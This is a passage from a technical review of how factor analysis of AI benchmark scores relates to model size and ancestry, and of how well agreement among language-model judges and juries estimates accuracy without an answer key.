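Floor and ceiling effects in benchmark scores can also change how many factors an analysis finds. If nearly every AI model gets a perfect score on a benchmark, or does no better than guessing, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Benchmarks of moderate difficulty may separate the weaker models, while hard ones separate only the strongest. A linear factor analysis can then split the benchmarks into factors by difficulty, as it can with single pass/fail items.

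This may have happened in the HELM data. Most of the tasks that defined reasoning were hard for the language models of the time, and the factor mainly distinguished the two strongest InstructGPT models. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tasks that most AI models do well, such as telling whether a film review is positive, load together on general language understanding. *From Benchmarks to Skills* notes that difficulty often matters more than subject. For example, it groups simple legal tasks with general language understanding, while harder legal tasks help to define a separate factor.

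Factor analysis can also miss an ability when many models score near chance, which is called a floor effect. Three of the mathematics tests that Ilić and Gignac used had only 29 to 51 questions each, and their median scores were between 29% and 33%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. A separate mathematics factor would have been hard to detect with such tests, so its absence from their model is weak evidence that mathematical ability doesn't vary separately.

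### Which benchmarks the analyst includes

A factor can appear only if several benchmarks depend on it. Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests, none of them spatial, and acknowledge that such a narrow set probably inflated the general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between their result and that of Burnell and colleagues partly to incomplete coverage. Human intelligence researchers spent decades assembling a broad enough set of tests, and AI models may need a different set.

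A standard set of benchmarks can miss some abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten AI models on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish a new factor, but adding several visual puzzles to the ten original benchmarks might well produce one.

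Including near-duplicate tests causes the opposite problem, because it can create a factor that reflects little more than repetition. Ilić and Gignac found that tests of European and US history correlated at 0.97, so they let the two tests' errors correlate. With three or four such tests, an exploratory analysis might have produced a history factor, even if AI models' knowledge of history depended only on their general knowledge.

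Benchmarks can also group together because they are scored the same way. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, the language model DeepSeek-R1 graded the 19 tasks that required written answers, while the other 25 had fixed options. Most of the eight factors consist mainly of one kind of task or the other. Writing an answer may require different skills from choosing one, but the factors could also reflect biases in DeepSeek-R1's grading. Regrading some of the written answers with a different judge would help separate these explanations.

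Even a broad set of benchmarks may form only weak groups. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. An analyst could describe that pattern as one factor or as one general factor with several small group factors, depending on the rule used to decide how many factors to keep.

### How factors get their names

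Factor analysis produces loadings, and researchers then name the factors. The same benchmark can end up under very different names. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, helps define "reasoning" for Burnell and colleagues but belongs to an "execution/fluency" group for Krakauer. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, it loads most heavily on specialised knowledge. HellaSwag asks how a short scene is most likely to continue. Ilić and Gignac chose it as a test of fluid reasoning, but Burnell and colleagues found that it loaded on comprehension.

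The names given to factors partly depend on the other benchmarks in each table. A factor shared by mathematics and coding looks like reasoning if the other benchmarks test summarising news articles, but it may look like routine execution if they test graduate-level physics.

Burnell and colleagues made naming the factors somewhat more systematic by having the paper's first author, an expert in cognitive science, label the main ability behind each task. The labels supported some of the names, but both tasks labelled as deductive reasoning loaded weakly on the reasoning factor, so the researchers suggested that this factor mainly represents complex inductive reasoning. They also acknowledged that naming factors is somewhat subjective.

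*From Benchmarks to Skills* gave language models the strongest loadings and a description of each task, and asked them to propose names for the factors. The researchers then refined the suggestions. The names changed little across prompts and language models, which makes the procedure easier to repeat but doesn't show that the names are right, because every model was interpreting the same loadings and descriptions. In the published prompt, the researchers also said that they treated the factors as skills and asked for a skill name for each. They didn't invite the answer that a factor was noise or a side effect of scoring.

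Some of the factor names are questionable. The factor for social and ethical judgment explains at most 14% of the variance in any one task. The factor for specialised medical, legal and scientific knowledge has its highest loading, 0.84, on BoolQ, which Burnell and colleagues had labelled a comprehension task.

Checking which AI models score high on a factor can help researchers name it better. Epoch AI's analyst first described the second component as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the results said it was Claude. Both descriptions fit the data, but the second suggests the component reflects one company's training priorities, which the list of benchmarks alone would not have shown.

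A stricter test of a factor's name would be to predict which new benchmarks will load on the factor before looking at their scores. If a factor called "precision" failed to predict scores on new tasks that require exact answers, analysts would have a good reason to drop the name.

### From differences between models to the inside of one model

All these analyses describe how AI models differ from one another, so an ability that every model has to the same degree produces no factor. If all current models could parse English grammar perfectly, for example, a factor analysis of their scores would not reveal that ability, however much each model relied on it.

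A general factor also doesn't have to correspond to a single mechanism. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of correlated tests, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the correlations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose AI models have 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark depends equally on a random 75 of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 56 skills, so they will correlate at about 0.75. Although these models have no general ability, a factor analysis will find one factor that explains about 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

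Developers' decisions can also make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which each ability needs separate work. In the contingent world, customers want models that can do everything, so the companies with the most money and data improve all the abilities at once, and benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

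Separate factors are just as hard to interpret. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. The training could produce this pattern by changing how a model responds to a prompt, even if the model has no separate systems for reasoning and predicting text.

Observational studies can still rule out a single ability as the full explanation for AI models' scores if the models reliably have different profiles of strengths. Epoch AI treats its second component as slight evidence of such differences, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. The studies can also identify benchmarks that add little new information about models similar to those already tested. But they can't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on mathematics alone,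 since that depends on what causes the correlations.

Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether its scores correlate with the general component. A high correlation would favour the deep world, since nobody would have worked on that ability separately. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

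## Whether the general factor is more than model size

Larger AI models tend to score higher on the general factor. Kearns notes that the comprehension factor in Burnell and colleagues' study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model). In Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, parameter count explained 25% of the variation in the general factor. Kearns argues from a third dataset that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. If so, a model's factor score adds little information beyond its published parameter count, and there may be no shared ability behind the scores.

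### How size and ancestry can create a general factor

Suppose a larger AI model is better at history because it can memorise more facts, and better at algebra because it can carry out longer calculations. These are separate improvements with a common cause. If the logarithm of size correlates at 0.8 with scores on each benchmark, and nothing else makes the scores correlate with each other, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A factor analysis will find one factor with loadings of 0.8, and that factor will be size.

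An analyst can check for this by calculating the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two benchmarks after controlling for size $s$:

$$r_{12 \cdot s} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1s}r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1s}^2)(1 - r_{2s}^2)}}.$$

In the example, the partial correlation is 0. If size correlated at only 0.5 with each benchmark, it would be 0.52, and size could not be the whole explanation.

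However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* gives the usual approximation for training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). Two AI models with 8 billion parameters differ fifteenfold in compute if one trains on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. Controlling for parameter count doesn't remove that difference, which can still make benchmark scores correlate. Release date matters too, as Krakauer's results showed, because developers keep finding better training data and methods.

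Shared ancestry can have the same effect. A base model is one that developers train further for particular uses. Suppose a leaderboard contains 50 versions of base model A and 50 of base model B. Among versions of the same base model, scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated, but A's versions average two standard deviations higher on every benchmark. Every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.5. With 100 rows the correlation looks precise, but it comes from a single comparison between A and B. Comparing two base models can reveal only one dimension, however many separate abilities they have.

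Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication. The leaderboard they study includes further-trained models, merges of several models, and copies stored at lower numerical precision.

### The case for a real ability

The general factor can correlate with model size and still measure more than size. Scores on a reading test for children aged six to twelve correlate strongly with age, but the test still measures reading. If increasing size gives AI models a real general ability, that ability will correlate with size, and controlling for size will remove some of the variation in ability.

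Comparing AI models of the same size is one way to tell the two readings apart. If there is a general ability that size only partly determines, models that do better than expected on one benchmark should also do so on others. This pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show such an ability, because training compute or ancestry could also produce it.

A stricter test is whether different causes raise scores in the same proportions. Suppose Algebra loads at 0.8 on a general ability and History at 0.4. Anything that acts only through that ability must raise Algebra by twice as many standard deviations as History, whether it is more parameters, more training text or a better training method. If these causes act in separate ways, there is no reason to expect the same ratio from each.

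### What controlling for parameter count changed

For each of the 19 BBH subtasks, Kearns fitted a logistic curve that predicted scores from the logarithm of parameter count. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variation, depending on the subtask. Kearns then correlated the residuals between subtasks. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

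Most of the correlation therefore remained after controlling for size. Size alone could produce an average correlation of 0.64 only if it explained about 64% of the variation in a typical subtask, and it explained less than that in every subtask. But the remaining 0.48 can't be attributed to general ability alone, because Kearns did not control for training tokens, release date or ancestry. Ancestry could matter because the full leaderboard's 4,576 entries came from only 64 architectures.

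The claim that the general factor is illusory comes mainly from the next step, in which Kearns compared factor models with and without a term that lets parameter count influence each factor. Some of these models used raw scores, and others used the logit transformation described earlier, which corrects for floors and ceilings.

| Factor model | Share of common variance for the largest factors | Share of each factor's variation explained by size |
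|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size term | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Logit scores, no size term | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Logit scores, size term | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The dominant factor disappears when Kearns transforms the scores, before size enters the analysis. The factor models in the second and third rows differ only in the size term, and their splits are almost identical. Kearns concludes that including size reveals the dominant factor to be an illusion, but he bases this on a comparison of the first row with the third, and those two models also differ in how they treat the scores.

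The new factors also do not separate capability from size. Size explains 38% to 55% of the variation in each of the three largest new factors, about as much as it explained in the original dominant factor. This is to be expected, because the size term represents size as a cause of capabilities. That assumption is close to the opposing view that a correlation with size is no reason to call a factor an illusion.

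The third factor model could still contain a general factor. Kearns allowed the three factors to correlate, and they probably do, since all three rise with model size. A second-order model could then explain those correlations by adding a general factor on which all three load. The split between factors also depends on the rotation, and one dominant factor can sometimes fit the same correlations as well as two similar ones.

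Kearns interprets the three factors as simple parsing and counting, semantic intuition, and multi-step reasoning. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before. This could reflect three capabilities that emerge in turn, but a single ability measured by easy, medium and hard subtasks would produce a similar pattern. The logit transformation reduces this problem but can't undo floor effects.

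Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time and estimating capabilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the relationship between these capabilities and scores on the missing subtask using the AI models in the bottom 80% on that subtask, then used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the factor model with a size term and 1.473 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

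That p-value comes from a test that does not account for both methods being evaluated on the same subtasks. A paired test on the published errors is more suitable, but its p-value is still about 0.18. The factor model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and about 70% of its total advantage came from one of them, Temporal Sequences. Even a significant difference would not have shown that the size term helped, because the methods differed in other ways too. The principal components came from untransformed scores and made no allowance for error.

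A third method in the same experiment, predicting from parameter count alone, is more informative about the general factor. Its average error was 3.561, and it did worse than both other methods on every subtask. A model's results on other subtasks clearly contain useful information that its parameter count does not, although some of that information may be about training compute or ancestry.

### Six benchmarks and more than 4,000 models

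Hardy and colleagues fitted their six structures to more than 4,000 entries from the same leaderboard. The ordinary bifactor model was among the best at predicting held-out answers, and it fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in every sample of questions.

The refits with shuffled questions show how much of that advantage came from flexibility alone. CFI was 0.76 for a single general factor, 0.84 for the bifactor model with the real groups and 0.80 with the shuffled ones, so nearly half of the bifactor model's advantage came from flexibility. RMSEA, which penalizes extra parameters more, was 0.059 for the single factor, 0.049 for the bifactor model and 0.058 for its shuffled version, so by this index nearly all the advantage came from the real groups. The benchmarks therefore measure something beyond the general factor, but the estimate of how much depends on the index.

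All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related, and some pairs of questions stayed correlated even after accounting for the factors. One possible cause is a trait that no benchmark is meant to measure, such as how reliably an AI model uses the required answer format. If that trait affected one question with a strength of 0.5 and another with a strength of 0.4, it would add 0.20 to their correlation.

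Such a trait could also inflate the general factor. In human data, bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors by absorbing leftover dependence of this kind. Hardy and colleagues say that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. Their general factor may therefore combine ability, scale and skill at taking tests.

### Differences between contributors

The researchers also divided the variance in benchmark scores among several sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, but these don't affect how AI models rank on any one benchmark. Contributors accounted for 8.6%, compared with 4.2% for architecture and 1.9% for the type of further training and deployment. Excluding the variance from benchmark difficulty, the contributors' share is about 15%.

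A contributor here is the account that submitted an AI model, combined with information about whether the model and its base are still available. Differences between contributors could have many causes, including training data, budget and the choice of base model. Contributors' effects on particular benchmarks accounted for only another 3.7%, so a contributor's AI models tended to be better or worse on benchmarks in general. Such differences strengthen a general factor whether or not the AI models share an ability.

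Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in scores to model size, including effects of size that vary between benchmarks, contributors and architectures. The average trend with size accounts for 13.5% of the variance, or 26% after removing benchmark difficulty. Size is therefore a major influence on the leaderboard, but much of the variation could have other explanations.

### Does size act through the general factor?

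To estimate how size affects each factor, Hardy and colleagues combined the bifactor model with a regression that controlled for further training and contributor. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 0.52. The estimates for the other five benchmark factors were between −0.08 and 0.13.

Apart from its extra effect on knowledge, model size therefore seems to affect scores mostly through the general factor. This fits the idea that scale increases a common ability, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the general factor represents whatever raises scores on all the benchmarks together. If size raised them in six separate ways, the factor would still reflect size, and the regression would give much the same result.

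Further training had a different pattern of effects. Models that used a chat template, which arranges the input as a conversation, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following. They scored 1.03 units lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and 0.22 units lower on the general factor. A single ability governing all performance could not produce this pattern. The researchers suggest a possible trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning, but their data are observational, and contributors who use chat templates may differ in other ways.

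Hardy and colleagues also asked how consistent the effect of size was. Their reliability index is

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the slopes around it. For raw benchmark scores, $R$ was 0.53. The slopes had a standard deviation nearly as large as their average (94% of it), so a single scaling law for all benchmarks and kinds of AI model would be misleading. For the general factor, $R$ was 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of only about 18% of the average.

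The researchers caution that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. The first reflects differences between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of further training, and benchmarks alone account for 30% of the variation in slopes. The second, as calculated in the paper's appendix, reflects how much the slope changed when the researchers sampled different questions. It shows that the relationship between size and the general factor doesn't depend on a particular set of questions, but not that the relationship is equally stable across developers or architectures, or that the factor is an ability.

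### The reshuffled top of the leaderboard

Ranking the models by the general factor instead of their average score changed the order moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But of the roughly 43 models in the original top 1%, only one stayed there. About 90% stayed within the top tenth, and 64% of the bottom 1% stayed at the bottom.

The top ranks changed more than the overall correlation would suggest. If both sets of scores were normally distributed and correlated at about 0.86 throughout, nearly half of the top 1% would have stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highest positions are very sensitive to noise in the leaderboard, such as differences between contributors.

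AI models may also drop in the new ranking for reasons other than noise. An AI model can have the highest average because of exceptional results on IFEval or MATH, and the general factor excludes the part of those skills that is specific to one benchmark. The regression also pulls each AI model's estimate towards the value predicted from its size, further training and contributor, so a small model with unusually good results could lose places because it is small. The new ranking is useful for studying the general factor, but it isn't necessarily better than the average for choosing which AI model to use.

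### Controlling for the base model

Comparing AI models that share a base model is stricter than controlling for parameter count. Two models trained further from the same base usually have the same size, architecture and original training data, so these cannot explain why one is better than the other.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a confounder, meaning a common cause that can make capabilities look related when neither affects the other. The method represents benchmark scores as a linear transformation of a few hidden capabilities, which may influence one another. It infers these capabilities and their causal order from differences in performance patterns between base models.

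Jin and colleagues infer that general problem-solving influences instruction following, which influences mathematical reasoning. If this is correct, the general capability is more than a summary of the others. Training that improved it should also improve mathematical reasoning, but training on mathematics alone would not necessarily improve general problem-solving.

The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that capabilities and scores are linearly related, that the base models differ in enough ways to separate the capabilities, and that no other hidden influence affects several capabilities at once. The last assumption is doubtful, because a contributor with better data might improve both instruction following and mathematics. Under the general theory, a recovered variable may also be a mixture of a capability and its causes, and the researchers still have to decide what to call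 it.

The way benchmarks are scored could also produce part of the inferred causal order. Suppose a mathematics benchmark rejects correct answers that aren't in the required format. Training an AI model to follow instructions would then raise its mathematics score without improving its reasoning, and this real effect on scores could be mistaken for a causal link between the capabilities.

The comparison within base models is also narrower than its conclusion suggests. Versions of one base model differ mainly in their further training, so the results may provide little evidence about how capabilities develop during the original training, when most of the effects of scale arise.

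### A separate starting point for each family

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, from December 2025, puts scale and ancestry in the same equation. For an AI model in family $l$ with observable features $x$, the hidden abilities are

$$\theta = \alpha_l + \beta' x.$$

The features are the logarithm of parameter count, the logarithm of training tokens and the product of the two. $\beta$ gives their effects, which are the same for every family. $\alpha_l$ is a hidden variable for the family, with one value per ability, that represents how efficiently the family turns size and data into performance.

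Suppose there is one ability and, with the same training data, ten times as many parameters add 1.0 to it. A 7-billion-parameter model from a family with $\alpha = 0.5$ would then be as able as a 70-billion-parameter model from a family with $\alpha = -0.5$. A factor analysis of their scores would show no difference in general ability, even though one model is ten times larger.

In this approach, $\beta$ shows which abilities improve with scale, and the correlations among the values of $\alpha$ show whether families that are unusually good at one ability for their scale are also unusually good at others. Positive correlations would be evidence of a general factor beyond size and training tokens, although they could also arise because some developers are better at everything.

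The method needs some construct labels, because the researchers fix the rotation by choosing anchor benchmarks for each ability, which they assume measure only that ability. Given these anchors and some standard technical conditions, they prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of model families grows. Adding more models to the same few families would not be enough. The number of families in their data is also inflated, because further-trained versions count as separate families.

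The equation's assumptions also partly determine the answer. It has no term for differences between AI models with the same family, size and training data, so it treats them as equally able and attributes any difference in their scores to chance. It also assumes that a family's efficiency is unrelated to the size of its AI models. If the developers with the best methods also build the largest models, the estimates will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to size.

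## Label-free estimates tested against a withheld answer key

Researchers can test label-free estimates by withholding an answer key they already have. They give a statistical method only the AI models' responses, have it estimate which answers are right or how accurate each model is, and then use the key to measure how far off the estimates are. Factor scores can't be tested this way, because nobody has a record of a model's true general ability to compare them with.

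The answer key also has to stay hidden while the researchers choose a method's settings, which is harder to guarantee. When Rozza and colleagues ran SkillAggregation, a competing method, they chose how long to train it after looking at its accuracy. They disclose this, and it presumably improved SkillAggregation's results, but nobody could choose the training length this way on questions without a key.

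### Nine small models as a jury

Rozza and colleagues gave 1,440 multiple-choice questions and 120 GSM8K mathematics problems to nine language models with at most 3 billion parameters each. They used a simplified Dawid-Skene model with a single reliability for each language model. They estimated these reliabilities with EM from unlabelled answers to half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half, repeating this for ten random splits.

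A language model's reliability determines how much its vote counts. If its reliability is $\pi$ and there are $m$ candidate answers besides the one it chose, the weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{\pi m}{1 - \pi}.$$

With four candidates, a reliability of 0.75 gives a weight of 2.20, a reliability of 0.50 gives 1.10, and guessing, at 0.25, gives zero. The weakest language model had an estimated reliability of 0.23, so its votes counted slightly against the answers it chose.

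The researchers also sampled eight answers per question from each language model, which let it divide its vote among several candidates. They compared weights estimated from agreement with weights calculated from the answer key:

| Weights | One answer per model | Eight samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Estimated from agreement | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Calculated from the answer key | 73.0% | 76.2% |

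Estimating the weights without the key therefore reduced performance little, if at all. The small advantage in the second column is not good evidence that agreement works better than the key. The key-based weights used only each language model's most likely answer, and a version that used all eight samples reached 76.6%. When the researchers also accounted for variability from refitting, the interval for the original difference ran from −0.6 to +2.0 points. More flexible methods trained on the key also did no better than the jury.

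The gain over the best single language model, which scored 75.0%, was modest and came mostly from GSM8K. That model answered about 60% of the GSM8K problems correctly, and the jury about 80%. On the two largest question sets, the jury only matched that model. Juries of three, averaged over all 84 possible groups, scored 0.7 points below their best member, while juries of seven averaged 1.8 points above theirs.

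The starting values mattered more than these results suggest. With one answer per language model, every split had a second solution that fitted the data better but got only about 9% of the questions right, because it rated the strongest language models as the least reliable. EM found the accurate solution when every reliability started at 0.6 and the inaccurate one when they all started at 0.3. The method succeeded partly because it started from the assumption that the language models were usually right.

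An analyst without the answer key could probably have noticed such a failure. In a related test with groups of three, the bad solutions agreed with the most popular answer on 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the other solutions.

### Repeated verdicts from one judge

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports a similar test, in which judges rated each item ten times, deciding whether a response to a reasoning question was correct. The test covered 42 settings, combining seven judges, three prompts and two sets of items (150 from VerifyBench and 100 from its harder version). Human labels served as the answer key.

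The study first fitted an ordinary latent class model, which treats the ten verdicts as independent. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that a judge accepts, missed the true value in all 42 settings, and it underestimated the judges' errors every time. Most items received nearly all acceptances or nearly all rejections, and a model that assumes independence can fit such consistent verdicts only if the judge's estimated error rates are very low.

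The study's beta-binomial model, which allows the verdicts on an item to be correlated, did much better. On VerifyBench, its intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings. However, they were 0.53 wide on average (for example, from 0.10 to 0.63). This width reflects how little one can learn from ten correlated verdicts, but it makes the intervals too imprecise for most practical purposes. On the harder set, the intervals contained the true value in only 12 of 21 settings.

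As mentioned earlier, the study assumes that a judge accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates is

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

A judge that accepts 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.7. In principle any positive gap is enough, but the size of the gap largely determined how well the method worked:

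| Acceptance gap $J$ | Settings | AUC for right against wrong responses | Average error in the estimated share of right responses | Average error in the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The last column is the most worrying because an analyst without a key would have to rely on the method's own estimate of the gap. For the weakest judges, that estimate was off by 0.62 on average, so the method can make a nearly useless judge look good. In the seven settings where the gap was zero or negative, the method ranked the responses worse than chance.

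### When AGORA beats Dawid-Skene

Many judges give ratings, such as 1 to 5, instead of a simple verdict. Ahn's AGORA needs fewer such ratings than Dawid-Skene, even when both models are correct. The proof covers scales with three to ten levels. With two levels, the methods are equally efficient, so AGORA should have no such advantage for pass/fail grading. If an item's true quality is continuous, Dawid-Skene's model is wrong, and the method generally can't reach the best possible accuracy, however many items it has.

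Ahn tested this on summaries, chatbot replies and translations that people had already rated. The judges were 100 random groups of five, drawn from ten language models. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings:

| Benchmark | Number of items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
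| SummEval (summaries) | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| WMT22 (translation) | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| WMT22 (translation) | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

The results fit the theory. With 50 items, Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain average because it had too many parameters to estimate. AGORA beat Dawid-Skene by about 0.03 with 50 items and by about 0.01 or less with all the items.

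The practical gains are small. Discarding the highest and lowest ratings of each summary and averaging the rest gave 0.536 with 50 items, closing most of the gap between the plain average and AGORA. Human ratings are also a weaker standard than an answer key, because a low correlation may reflect disagreement among the human raters as well as errors by the judges.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

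The simplest label-free estimate of an AI model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the other models' consensus. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested this estimate with eye charts made up of letter Es facing left, right, up or down. Versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini read the charts in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode. Their accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with the majority reading was 0.998.

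There is a simple reason for such a high correlation. When the consensus is right, a model agrees with it exactly when the model is right too. Agreement can therefore differ from accuracy only on items where the consensus is wrong, and if the consensus is wrong on 4% of items, the two figures can't differ by more than 4 percentage points. The 0.998 mainly shows that the consensus was usually right on these charts. (Each model also contributed to the consensus, which raises the correlation slightly.)

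Agreement on the chart where every E faced right is weak evidence that the models can see which way the letter faces. All the models scored between 88% and 100% on this chart, but Gemini, and Grok in its fast mode, also tended to answer "right" when they misread other charts. A model that ignored the picture and always answered "right" would have had perfect accuracy on this chart and near-perfect agreement with the consensus.

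On the chart where every E faced up, the consensus would probably have been wrong if the pool had contained only Claude and Gemini. Both scored 0% in fast mode, and they scored 35% and 7% respectively in reasoning mode, while GPT read the chart almost perfectly in both modes. A model's consistency with itself was no better a guide to accuracy than consensus. Gemini in fast mode gave every E on a chart the same direction in 96% of trials, yet it was the least accurate of the eight.

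*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) used agreement between AI models to estimate which tasks they can do, rather than which model is best. Three language models inferred people's race, religious sect or caste from their names in eight settings. Ranking the settings by average agreement between pairs of models gave almost the same order as ranking them by the models' average accuracy, with only two neighbouring settings swapped (rank correlation 0.98).

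The levels of agreement and accuracy matched less well. Agreement was 4 to 14 percentage points higher than accuracy in six settings, including all five that involved race in the United States. In South Carolina, for example, the models agreed 85% of the time but were right only 71% of the time. In the other two settings, which involved caste in India, agreement was 4 and 12 points lower than accuracy. Agreement was a good early sign of which tasks were feasible, but a poor estimate of accuracy.

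### Models that make the same mistakes

When models share mistakes, they agree more often than they are correct. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) for the point that agents built on similar models err together. Rozza and colleagues found that when two language models in their pool were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 43% of the time, compared with about 32% expected if their errors were independent.

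Surprisingly, the excess over chance was no higher for pairs of language models that shared a lineage (10.3 points) than for pairs that did not (11.6 points). This is a reason not to assume that models from different companies make independent mistakes. But all ten related pairs seem to come from one family, Qwen2.5, so the comparison is weak evidence about lineages in general.

Shared mistakes violate conditional independence, and a small example shows the effect. Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of answers. On a fifth of the answers, all three are wrong together. On the rest, each is right with probability 0.875, independently of the others. Any two judges then agree on

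$$0.2 + 0.8 \times (0.875^2 + 0.125^2) = 0.825$$

of the answers. The earlier calculation for three judges, which assumes independent errors, turns this agreement rate into an accuracy of 90%. It counts the shared mistakes as evidence of skill.

The example also suggests why label-free estimates can rank the judges correctly even when they misstate the judges' accuracy. If shared mistakes inflate every judge's estimate by a similar amount, the best judge still comes first. Rozza and colleagues found this pattern with two earlier label-free methods. The estimated accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, but they were too high for every language model, by 14 points on average with one method and 10 with the other. The jury was also overconfident. Its confidence averaged 99%, but only 77% of its answers were right. Part of this overconfidence came from counting the eight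 samples as independent evidence.

### Modelling the shared cause

A natural response is to add the shared cause to the statistical model as a second factor. For example, if judges prefer long answers regardless of quality, their ratings will agree partly because of length, making length a confounder.

CARE (Zhao et al., 2026) aims to separate quality from such confounders. It splits the ratings into a low-rank part, which a few hidden factors can explain, and a sparse part, which is mostly zeros. But Chang and Zhang point out that such methods still need an assumption or a rule of thumb to decide which factor is quality. If all the judges cared more about length than quality, the strongest factor would be length.

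In Ahn's comparison, CARE did slightly better than a plain average on the full datasets but no better with 50 items, and it did worse than AGORA throughout. These benchmarks may not have contained strong confounders, so this is a limited test of the idea.

Rozza and colleagues tried something similar by adding a "lure" to their model, a wrong answer that several language models might all give. This left accuracy almost unchanged with single answers and lowered it by about half a point with eight samples, so shared errors are apparently easier to detect than to correct for.

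Another approach is to test whether the judges' verdicts change when the question is changed slightly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* scores the risk that a panel's majority verdict is wrong. The score combines how divided the panel is, how well each judge's confidence matches a prediction from the other judges, and, where the data allow, how much verdicts change when the answers are swapped or the grading instructions are altered. In one case, all the judges preferred the first answer and human raters preferred the second. There was no disagreement within the panel to flag the error, but its verdicts were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

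The score identified wrong verdicts better than four simpler measures did on all five benchmarks, including among items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. But even among the half of the items with the safest scores, between 6% and 24% of the verdicts were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

### What every model misses

Agreement among models alone can't establish their accuracy when their errors may depend on one another. Chang and Zhang prove that adding models doesn't help if they all judge an item by the same features, such as how polished a paper looks.

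They give an invented example in which three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers and pass 200 of them to human experts, who accept 120. So 60% of the papers passed on were acceptable, but it is unknown how many of the other 800 were, because no expert read them. The AI reviewers may have found all of the acceptable papers or as few as 13% of them.

The overlap between reviewers gives a clue. Each reviewer alone found 30 of the accepted papers, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found 12. Among the papers that the third reviewer missed, the first two therefore found 30 each on their own and 6 in common. If their finds were independent, the number that all three missed would be

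$$\frac{30 \times 30}{6} = 150.$$

If the reviewers instead tend to find the same papers, which is more likely, there are at least 150 acceptable papers, and the reviewers found at most 44% of them. Overlap can't show that they found most of the acceptable papers, because there may be some that none of the three could find.

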